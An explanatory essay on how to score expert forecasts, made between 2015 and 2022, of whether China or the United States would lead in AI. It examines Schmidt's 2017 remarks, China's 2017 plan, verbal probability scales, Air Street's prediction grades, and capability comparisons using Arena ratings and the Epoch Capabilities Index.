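# Scoring the 2015–2022 expert forecasts of which country would lead in AI

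## What was forecast, and what prompted it

Between about 2015 and 2022, many people publicly forecast which country would lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). They included technology executives, investors, government officials, scholars, think-tank analysts and users of forecasting websites. Most addressed whether and when China would overtake the United States. Some named a year, while others predicted only the direction of change. Several of the named years have passed, so at least part of what the forecasters said can now be checked.

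### What "leading" can mean

Forecasters used "lead" to mean at least three things, often without choosing among them. A leading country could be the one with the most capable AI systems, the one with the most or the best AI researchers, or the one whose companies, officials and citizens used AI most widely.

Capability and research came apart in 2016. That year AlphaGo, a program for playing the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players, and its developer DeepMind belonged to Google. An American company therefore owned what was probably the best-known AI system in the world. Yet US officials conceded, in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), that the United States no longer published the most journal articles on deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress. It had also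 lost first place in articles with at least one citation. (AlphaGo is an awkward case in another way. DeepMind is a British firm with its main laboratory in London, so anyone keeping score has to decide whether the credit goes to the laboratory's country or the owner's.)

A country can also trail in researchers and still lead on a particular system. According to Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* (2019), China had about 18,200 AI scientists and engineers at the end of 2017, against roughly 29,000 in the United States. It ranked second in the world on that count but only sixth in top researchers (the most productive and most cited). But Gregory Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), credited the Chinese company Baidu with achieving better-than-human speech recognition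 a year before any Western firm.

A country can also use AI widely while lagging in the hardware behind it. China was an early and heavy user of facial recognition. Allen described street screens in Shenzhen that showed jaywalkers' names and faces, which the police had matched using that technology. But in 2019 Zheng Nanning, who directs an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, told Scientific American that the country lagged in AI hardware and lacked expertise in designing chips for advanced systems.

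Even these divisions may be too coarse. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) doubted that one nation could lead in AI "generally", because different applications need different data and much of the best work crosses borders. They gave the example of a Chinese company whose language software serves Chinese speakers better than any other product in the world, but which could not necessarily sell the same service in other languages.

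### A few technical terms

Most of the AI in these forecasts is machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples instead of engineers writing them. The result is a model, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a model means running it on many examples and changing the parameters slightly each time to reduce its errors. In deep learning, the model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units connected by the parameters.

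Training an AI model takes data, skilled people, and compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Forecasters disagreed about which of these was scarce. Those who thought it was data tended to favour China because of its large online population, while those who thought it was compute had to consider who made the chips.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-3, a text-writing model from the American company OpenAI, was a frontier model in 2020 but is far from being one now. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such models make it harder to count who uses whose AI, because people running their own copy don't have to tell the developer.

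The usual measure of research is citations, which are references in one paper to an earlier one. Analysts treat a large number of them as a rough sign that other researchers found the work useful. Michael Sellitto, then deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argued in the institute's *AI Report* (2021) that a count of papers may show only that a country has many researchers publishing, while citations show whether their ideas have an impact. Statisticians often express citations as a ratio. In NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators*, a US government series, a citation impact of 1.0 means a country's AI papers are cited at the world rate.

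The measure has two weaknesses for forecasting. Citations take years to build up, so they describe the past. Field Cady and Etzioni warned of this about their own projections in *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019). The answer also depends on which papers one counts. In 2020 China passed the United States in its share of citations to AI journal articles, but the United States was still ahead in conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. Its conference papers were also cited more than China's. Sellitto called the picture "not entirely clear".

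### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul and won four of five games. Go is an old and prestigious game in China. Kai-Fu Lee, a former Google and Microsoft executive who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that more than 280 million Chinese watched the match. He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into its space programme.

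In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. This time few people in China could watch online, because censors blocked Google's broadcast (Mcdonald, 2017, *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*).

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan shaped later forecasts more than any other document because it set dates for China's ambitions. The targets below come from the English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). RMB is the Chinese currency.

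| Deadline | Standing China was to reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide; industry in the international "first echelon" | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; *some* technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
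| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications at world-leading levels; China "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

The State Council also set softer goals. It wanted initial ethical norms for AI in some areas by 2020, an initial body of AI law by 2025, and a more comprehensive one by 2030.

The money targets are fairly easy to check, given an agreed definition of the industry, but the targets for standing are hard to check because the plan has no measure of a "world-leading level". Commentators also misstated the dates. Allen wrote that China had announced it would lead the world by 2025, but the plan sets that goal for 2030 and aims for only partial leadership by 2025. When speakers from these years repeat the 2030 target, they may be predicting that China will meet it or only restating the goal.

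The plan's passage on China's weaknesses is quoted less often. The plan said that China lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that it had far too few leading specialists. It ranked China second in the world for AI papers. Nine months earlier, US officials had also described their country as behind, writing that it was no longer first in deep-learning articles.

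It is uncertain how far the Go matches caused the plan. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* (2017) cites a New York Times report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government said that the defeats had played a role. But Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, said in Metz's *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent* (2018) that the American plans of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus". Chinese officials had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016 to carry out an internet policy from 2015, before either match. CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* is an English translation of that earlier plan. The matches probably raised the priority of work that was already under way.

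The United States was slow to react. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) described the country as "mostly wringing its hands" while the Trump administration tried to cut government spending on science. In February 2018 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, complained to Metz that the United States had no central national strategy. Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office at the time, replied that AI had been a priority since the administration's first day.

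A year later President Trump signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which launched the American AI Initiative. Its starting premise is that the United States already leads the world in AI research and deployment. Congress then wrote the aim of "continued United States leadership" in AI research into law. The provisions took effect in January 2021 and now appear in the United States Code as the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020).

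Congress had also set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to study the problem. In its *Final Report* of March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could surpass the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade "if current trends do not change". The forecast was conditional on those trends continuing, and the commissioners were trying to stop it from coming true. They asked the government to double non-defense funding for AI research and development every year, until it reached $32 billion a year by 2026. They also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, a concern the government took further in October 2022 with export controls.

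On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that the general public could use. That date is a sensible end point for the forecasts because anyone forecasting later knew that an American company had produced a widely discussed AI system, and deserves less credit for expecting American companies to do well.

### Who made the forecasts

Most of the forecasters stood to gain if others believed them, though that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Google was trying to get back into the Chinese market when Schmidt attended the Ke Jie match, as Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game of Go* (2017) noted. Later that year he warned an American audience about China's ambitions. Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) listed executives of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon among his 14 fellow commissioners. All three companies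 sell cloud computing, and the commission recommended that the government pay for researchers to use it.

Investors had a more direct interest. Kai-Fu Lee, who ran a fund dedicated to AI companies in China, told Metz that China would become one of the most powerful AI countries, "if not the most powerful". The funding trend supported him, since by his account Chinese startups took 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, more than American startups for the first time. But the United States had almost certainly regained the lead by 2020, when Stanford HAI put private AI funding at over $23 billion in the United States and $9.9 billion in China. That gap is wide enough to support the conclusion even though the two sources may have counted funding differently.

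Officials who made forecasts also had policies to defend and budgets to seek. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump White House announced that the United States remained the world leader in AI and that a new federal office would help to keep it there "for many years to come". Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the translators of China's 2017 AI plan, read its targets partly as the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and hoped AI would keep it relevant. If they are right, the targets reflect what the ministry wanted to fund as well as what people in Beijing expected.

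Scholars had mainly their reputations at stake, though some were judging the prospects of their own field. Zheng, for instance, thought in 2019 that China would catch up with American and British innovation in basic theory and algorithms in five to ten years. Think-tank analysts usually wrote to change policy. Allen called Chinese dominance "likely in the absence of a massive shift in U.S. policy". Such a warning is hard to score because, if China doesn't dominate, the analyst can say that U.S. policy shifted enough to prevent it. Forecasting crowds, such as the users of Metaculus, had the least to gain from favoring a particular answer. They enter probabilities on precisely worded questions, and the site scores their forecasts when the answer is known.

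Nearly all of these forecasters compared only two countries. That left out Britain, where DeepMind did its work, and Canada, which had trained or employed several of the founders of deep learning. It also made the forecasts easier to get right, since someone guessing at random would be right about half the time.

A correct forecast is weak evidence of good judgment. In January 2021 the White House expected American leadership to continue, and credited its own efforts as well as companies and universities. Even if American leadership did continue, that explanation could still be wrong, and there would be no particular reason to trust a forecaster who relied on the same reasoning next time. Scoring the forecasts of these years therefore means finding out who was right and whether they were right for the reasons they gave.

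## Collecting forecasts and turning them into checkable claims

Before checking any forecasts, a scorer has to decide which ones to count and what each one means. Both decisions can be biased, especially when the scorer already knows what happened. Working in a fixed order reduces that risk but can't remove it.

### Choosing what to collect

The scorer should fix the period and the types of source before searching, to avoid the temptation to stretch the period by a few months to include a badly wrong forecast. The period can run from 1 January 2015 to 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sources might be speeches, testimony, government documents, books, think-tank reports, interviews and questions on forecasting websites.

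Researchers should search as hard for forecasts of continued American leadership as for forecasts of Chinese leadership. Forecasts that the United States would stay ahead are harder to find because they seldom make headlines, unlike forecasts of Chinese dominance. They tend to appear as asides, or as doubts about China's chips or universities. One workable method is to pair search phrases ("China will overtake" with "China will not catch up"), run them in English and Chinese, and read the same number of results for each.

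Starting from famous quotations is quicker, but it can badly distort the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people predicted that China would lead by some date and another 40 predicted that the United States would. If newspapers quoted half of the predictions about China and a tenth of those about the United States, a collection of famous quotations would contain 20 predictions for China and 4 for the United States. Half of all 80 forecasters would be right whichever of the two countries led at the deadline. But only 17% of the famous predictions would be right if the United States led, compared with 83% if China did.

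A forecast can also become famous because of how it turned out. People quote old forecasts that proved badly wrong or strikingly right far more often than dull ones that came true.

### From a quotation to a claim

For each forecast, the scorer records the date, exact wording, deadline, any condition and the main reason given, all from the original speech or text. Recording the reason at this stage stops the scorer from later crediting the forecaster with whichever argument looks best in hindsight.

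The next step is to split compound statements into separate claims. Zheng Nanning's 2019 forecast that China would catch up in basic theory and algorithms in five to ten years contains one claim about theory and one about algorithms, and neither is overdue until 2029. But claims from one speaker tend to be right or wrong together, so results are worth reporting by speaker as well as by claim. Otherwise, someone who made six claims in one speech would count six times.

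Each claim needs an outcome measure and a threshold, which the scorer should write down before looking at outcomes. Few forecasters from these years supplied either. In 2026, by contrast, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would score 160 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. This claim is complete because it names a country, a measure, a threshold and a deadline, and it comes with a probability. Even so, one reader asked whether the group had set a lower threshold for a similar forecast in April.

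When a speaker named no measure, the scorer can take one from the subject of the surrounding passage or, if that doesn't supply one, use a default chosen in advance for all speakers. Conventions also help, such as reading "by 2025" as the end of 2025. If a statement still has no usable meaning, the scorer should mark it "too vague to score" rather than invent a meaning for it. Ideally, the person who sets the thresholds doesn't check the outcomes, although anyone working in 2026 already has some idea of which country leads.

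### Eric Schmidt's remarks of November 2017

One of the best-known quotations of the period shows why the original matters. It comes from Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who was speaking at a summit held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Defense Department's report of the event, *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says* (Garamone, 2017), gives the date as 1 November.

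The wording comes from CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), a transcript that Gregory Allen helped prepare. The moderator asked how the United States compared with China in AI talent and innovation. Schmidt replied that he had read China's new AI strategy and found it simple. "By 2020 they will have caught up," he said. By 2025 they would be "better than us", and by 2030 they would "dominate the industries of AI". He then stressed that the Chinese government had said this.

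Later an audience member asked Schmidt to rate the probability that the United States would still be a dominant AI player in five years, compared with China. He gave no number but said, "I'm assuming that our lead will continue over the next five years". He expected China to catch up extremely quickly and "possibly" be at the same level as the United States in five years, but he found it hard to see how China could have passed it by then.

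Press reports kept different parts of Schmidt's remarks. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, presented the sequence as his own forecast, although the article also quoted the remark about a five-year lead. The Washington Examiner reported in *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* that Schmidt had derived the sequence from Beijing's stated goals. Lavoix, who runs a strategic-foresight firm, wrote that Schmidt "believed" the sequence. Her quotation reordered his sentences and omitted the one attributing the sequence to the Chinese government.

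If Schmidt was restating Beijing's goal, the three dates in the sequence are Beijing's, and his own forecast is his answer about the next five years. If the sequence was his own forecast, all of the claims below are his.

| Claim | Deadline | If the sequence is a restated goal | If it is his own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is level with the United States | End of 2020 | Beijing's claim | Schmidt's claim |
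| China is ahead of the United States | End of 2025 | Beijing's claim | Schmidt's claim |
| China dominates the AI industries | End of 2030 | Beijing's claim | Schmidt's claim |
| The United States has kept its lead, and China has not passed it | 1 November 2022 | Schmidt's claim | Schmidt's claim |
| The two countries are roughly level | 1 November 2022 | Schmidt's claim, hedged with "possibly" | Schmidt's claim, hedged with "possibly" |

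The two readings conflict over 2021 and most of 2022. If China had caught up by the end of 2020, the American lead would have ended almost two years before Schmidt expected. The 2025 date does not create a conflict, since someone could consistently expect the United States to lead until late 2022 and China to be ahead three years later.

Schmidt's statement is better read as a restatement of China's goal than as his own forecast. He attributed the sequence to the Chinese government as soon as he had finished it, and he gave a slower timetable when someone asked for his own view. There is some evidence that he was making a forecast. He didn't correct another questioner who said he had put China ahead by 2020, a stronger claim than any he had made, and he plainly wanted the audience to take the dates seriously. But that is different from predicting that Beijing would meet them. The choice of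 reading affects his record because the United States still had the more capable models at the end of 2020.

Schmidt also overstated the plan, which aimed for only partial leadership by 2025 and set no goal of surpassing the United States. Anyone scoring Beijing's targets should therefore take them from the plan itself.

All five claims still lack a measure. The question was about talent and innovation, while Schmidt's answer also covered industry. A scorer might call the two countries level if the best Chinese model matches what the best American model could do six months earlier, and call China dominant if its companies earn more than half of the world's AI revenue. Other thresholds would be defensible if the scorer chose them before scoring.

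Defense One quoted Schmidt as saying that the American lead would continue for five years "and then" China would catch up, which puts the catching up after 2022. The CNAS transcript has no "then", but CNAS edited it for clarity, so the wording still needs to be checked against the video.

The same talk contained another forecast, which attracted much less attention. Schmidt said that if anyone invented general intelligence, it would be DeepMind in London. He gave no deadline, and a scorer would again have to decide whether to credit Britain or the United States.

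### Conditions and warnings

A conditional forecast is a prediction that one thing will happen if another does. The scorer first has to check whether the condition was met. If it was, the forecast is scored like any other. If it wasn't, the forecast is excluded, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the condition been met.

Many conditions are as vague as the forecasts attached to them. For example, the NSCAI's 2021 warning about China overtaking the United States applied only if current trends continued, and some trend always changes. The American export controls of October 2022 greatly changed one of the trends that concerned the commissioners, so a generous scorer could say that the forecast no longer applied. It is better to write down in advance what would count as a change. For instance, a scorer could decide that the condition held if non-defense funding for AI research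 stayed below half of the $32 billion a year that the commissioners wanted by 2026. If it is still arguable whether the condition held, the scorer can calculate the results with and without the forecast to see whether they differ.

Warnings meant to change policy are also hard to turn into checkable claims. Fortune (2020) described Schmidt and several politicians as apparently stoking fears of Chinese dominance to create urgency about AI funding. In July 2020, according to *Ex-Google Boss Says Artificial Intelligence Will Be Key to U.S. National Security* (Uberti, 2020), Schmidt warned at a Brookings Institution event that the United States could fall behind rivals such as China unless it made AI a cornerstone of national security. A scorer should take his exact words from the transcript, Brookings Institution's *Reorienting National Security for the AI Era* (2020), rather than from the newspaper.

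The "unless" in that warning makes it conditional on the country failing to act. The "could" is a bigger problem, because people sensibly warn about events they think have a 20% chance of happening, so a warning alone doesn't show that the speaker expected the event. Unless the speaker also said how probable it was, the verdict should be "too vague to score". Under this rule, people who warn often aren't penalized when the event doesn't occur, but they also get no credit when it does.

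### "Likely", with no number

Allen called Chinese dominance "likely" without a massive shift in US policy. A scorer has to turn such a word into a probability before using it in a calculation. Intelligence analysts have long had this problem. CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by the analyst Sherman Kent, describes officials judging how likely a Soviet attack was and then looking for words that would convey their exact judgment to readers.

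US intelligence agencies now have an official scale of probability terms, set out in *ICD 203* by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each term has an accepted synonym, such as "probable" for "likely".

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
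| Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Other organisations assign different ranges to the same words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several scales, in which "likely" means 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

Ordinary readers' interpretations of probability words vary far more than the official scales do. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability that the writers could have meant. They compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the overlap by the total span of the two. For example, someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shares 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%, out of a total span of 19, which is a match of 53%. The average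 match was 32% among people who saw only the words, and 66% when the official numbers appeared in brackets beside the words.

Specialists also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland took it to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Avalanches are rare enough that 10% may feel high, so this is probably an extreme case. But the same thing could happen with a forecast that a rising power will overtake the leader.

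Average readings of a word like "likely" vary less than individual readings. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects earlier results, including a 1967 study in which the mean reading of "likely" was 72% and a 1982 study in which the middle half of readings ran from 55% to 85%. The official American range of 55–80% is therefore a reasonable choice for an American think-tank analyst such as Allen. The scorer should calculate the result at both ends of the range, because if the event did not happen, the Brier score (the squared difference between the probability and what happened) would be 0.30 at 55% and 0.64 at 80%.

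"Possible" should not be converted to a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports a synthesis of 20 studies that found broad agreement across populations on most of 52 expressions, with "possible" the notable exception. This is one reason not to score Schmidt's remark that the two countries would "possibly" be level by 2022.

Vague words become vaguer in combination. NathanBarnard (2024), in *China-AI forecasts*, thought it "very unlikely" that China would seriously challenge American and allied companies in the race for transformative AI without significant political reforms. Such reforms seemed "very unlikely" too while Xi Jinping was alive. At 5–20% for each, the overall chance of a challenge in Xi's lifetime could be as low as 4% or as high as 36%, because Barnard didn't say how probable a challenge would be if the reforms did come. (The low figure is 5% of 80%, and the high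 one is 20% of 80% plus the whole of the 20% chance of reform.)

### The State of AI Report's grades

Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* (2026) contains the longest published record of checked AI forecasts close to this subject. The report is an annual survey from a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies. Each edition since 2018 has made predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. According to the 2026 edition, Air Street has graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

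Only a few predictions involved China. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the grades and reasons for all 69, including these:

| Edition | Prediction | Grade | Air Street's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A lab in China makes a significant research breakthrough | Hit | Chinese labs won a video-recognition contest and trained an image model in four minutes |
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war | Miss | It did not happen within the year |
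| 2020 | New Chinese and European defence AI companies together raise over $100 million | Miss | Funding fell short |
| 2024 | An open-source model beats OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests | Hit | The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so |
| 2025 | A Chinese lab overtakes the American labs on a major leaderboard | Hit | The Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web-development leaderboard in July 2026 |

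The 2025 prediction is the only one in the table about taking the lead, and its grade is questionable. Before the verdict, Air Street wrote in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad capability. It then graded the prediction a hit for first place in one kind of task, while noting that this was not overall supremacy. The prediction required only "a major leaderboard", so the grade fits its wording, but by the essay's standard it should have been a miss. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) gave a looser version, in which the Chinese lab had only to top "a global leaderboard".

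Two more predictions graded as hits fell short of their own thresholds. One called for a model that would match the best image-recognition score with a tenth of the parameters. The model credited with the hit scored slightly lower and had about a fifth of the parameters. The other required ten times the training data of an earlier model, and the reported figures work out to 9.3 times. Air Street also says it never edits a prediction's wording, but according to its scorecard, the 2024 edition broadened a 2023 prediction about AI companies buying chip companies to include building them, and Air Street graded that prediction a hit too.

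Air Street graded some other predictions strictly. It claimed five hits out of ten for 2024, but *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought it could have claimed seven or eight. Counting the leaderboard prediction and the two near misses as failures would lower the overall hit rate from 48% to 43%, and adding two or three hits for 2024 would bring it most or all of the way back. The overall rate is therefore probably about right, despite errors in some of the grades.

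The 2018 to 2022 editions of Air Street's report contain 39 graded predictions, of which 21 were hits, but none was about which country would lead in AI. The predictions were also made without probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the hit rate was better or worse than Air Street expected. Air Street argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events were improbable. That is fair, but without an estimate of how improbable they were, readers can't tell how much skill the hits required.

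### A disputed list of failed predictions

In 2025 a user of LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI risk, posted *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* The user listed "bad predictions" by prominent members of the community, accused them of underestimating China and failing to admit it, and added a shorter list of good predictions. The user sorted the predictions after seeing the outcome and published no rule for choosing them, so we can't tell from the lists how often the community was wrong.

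Some of the people quoted objected that the list had removed the context. The journalist Garrison Lovely's article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, had criticised an official's claim that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Lovely replied that the article had pointed out that a 793-page government report offered no evidence for such a race, but had not denied that there was one. Connor Leahy, an AI executive quoted as seeing "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries", replied that this was one line from a two-year-old podcast and had described the situation at the time.

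Leahy's defence is only partly convincing, because a statement about risk is normally a claim about the future. Lovely's defence is stronger, because someone can doubt the evidence for a claim without predicting that the claim is false.

The argument then stalled because the two sides had no agreed criteria. The post's author asked Lovely what would count as proof of error, and Lovely suggested a dramatic step such as the Chinese government gathering large amounts of compute into projects that it owned or contracted. The author rejected that test and said that Chinese labs had "obviously caught up". Lovely was talking about the government's intentions and the author about the quality of Chinese models, so both could be right. If they had agreed on a threshold beforehand, they would have seen at once that they were arguing about different claims.

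Paraphrase caused problems here too. The essayist Gwern had relied on a podcast by Steve Hsu to argue that nobody in China was racing. A reader quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* checked the transcript and called Gwern's account "somewhat lossy". Hsu had reported "quiet confidence" in China that it would get its AI training done, which does not suggest indifference.

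Most of the quotations date from after 2022, so they fall outside the period anyway. They include Barnard's forecast of February 2024 and a sentence from a 2023 essay by the user Eva_B, *The AGI race between the US and China doesn't exist*. The list quotes Eva_B as saying that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the United States on AGI, but omits the end of the sentence, which limited the claim to competing "primarily via scaling Large Language Models".

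The list left out a more checkable forecast from the same essay. Eva_B predicted that Chinese language models would stay weaker, or that if a developer released a powerful one, it would cause a political scandal and the government would shut it down. The obvious test is DeepSeek-R1, which narrowly beat o1 on several reasoning and coding benchmarks and which the government did not shut down. Eva_B could still reply that the best American models remained stronger, since the essay didn't specify how large a gap counted as "weaker".

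## Measuring which country has the most capable AI

Whether Chinese AI has caught up depends on the measure, and the common measures disagree. In July 2026, analysts estimated that one Chinese model, Kimi K3, lagged by anywhere from a few weeks to about six months. Their estimates differed mostly because they compared different things.

### What to compare

A country can lead by having the single best model or by having more strong ones. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, wrote that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. "Dozens" seems too high for the most capable models. On 1 September 2026, two American developers and no Chinese developer had a model scoring above 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI.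 Five American and three Chinese developers had a model above 155, and six American and four Chinese developers had one above 150. Epoch had no scores for ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu, so the Chinese counts may be a little low.

The best-known count of models comes from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. The PDF lists 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, but the chapter's web page lists 59 and 35. Stanford doesn't explain the difference. The two versions most likely used different snapshots of the same database, which Epoch maintains by hand and keeps updating with older models. A footnote dates the PDF's snapshot to 12 February 2026. The web figures are also higher by nearly the same proportion (18% and 17%), as one would expect if Epoch had added more models. Either way, the United States leads by about five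 to three. But "notable" can mean historically important or highly cited as well as capable, so the count is a poor measure of which country has the best AI.

Another choice is whether to count models that the public can't use. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company gave selected organisations access on 7 April. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated the model's Epoch score at 161. The best American model on general release in late February scored 156, so counting Mythos Preview from that date would have added about five points to the American lead. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and outsiders rarely know when a model was finished, so public release dates are the more practical basis for scoring forecasts. They probably understate the American lead, though, and scaling01 thought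 that longer safety testing at American labs might hide another month of that lead.

The scorer also has to choose between a gap in scores and a lag in time. A lag is easier to understand, but there are two kinds. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it remains a forecast until the follower gets there. The two can differ widely. When the Chinese company 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023, the backward-looking lag was about eight months, because OpenAI's GPT-4 had been the first American model to score as high. But GPT-4 had scored much higher than Yi-34B. On Epoch's current scores, Chinese developers did not pass GPT-4 until September 2024, so the forward-looking lag from its release was 18 months.

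### Arena ratings

Arena is a website on which people compare chatbots. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Arena then fits a rating to each model so that the differences between ratings match the votes as closely as possible. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them, ignoring ties, is:

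1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the top American model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. With a gap of 39 points, voters would be expected to prefer the American model's answer 56% of the time. Fortune (2026) put GPT-4 above 1,300 and the best Chinese model below 1,000 in May 2023. A gap of 300 points implies that GPT-4 would have won about 85% of the votes.

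Stanford expressed the March gap as 2.7% (39 divided by 1,464) and called the gap "effectively closed". The percentage has no useful meaning because Arena ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. The 56% win rate is the better number to report because it would stay the same in both cases.

Even a model's win rate in head-to-head votes reflects only the differences voters notice. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, and a voter who can't check a difficult proof may choose the one that is written more clearly.

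### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch compares AI models' results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. A simple average would be unfair because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them.

Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *s* for how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is:

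1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer program searches for the values that best fit all the known results. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150.

The formula also accounts for the way an easy benchmark can hide a gap in capability. If the slope is 0.1, two models with capabilities of 150 and 160 would score 50% and 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, but 98% and 99% on one of difficulty 110.

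Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). In mid-March 2026 the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.5 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. At 14 points a year, that gap of 10.3 points is equivalent to about nine months.

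Arena showed a 2.7% gap in the same month that Epoch's index showed a nine-month lag. Both can be true because frontier models improve quickly and people voting on ordinary requests notice only part of the improvement. A forecast of near-parity for early 2026 would look right on Arena and wrong on Epoch's index.

Converting a gap in points to months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, although 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate. Top scores rise in jumps when companies release new models, so a lag measured between release dates can differ from one calculated from a trend.

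### What the measurements found

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides used different tests, as these CAISI scores show for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison.

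| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Math Tournament problems | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language, not public | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models scored almost the same on school mathematics, both near the maximum. The gap was far larger on the two private tests, which developers can't easily train for. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

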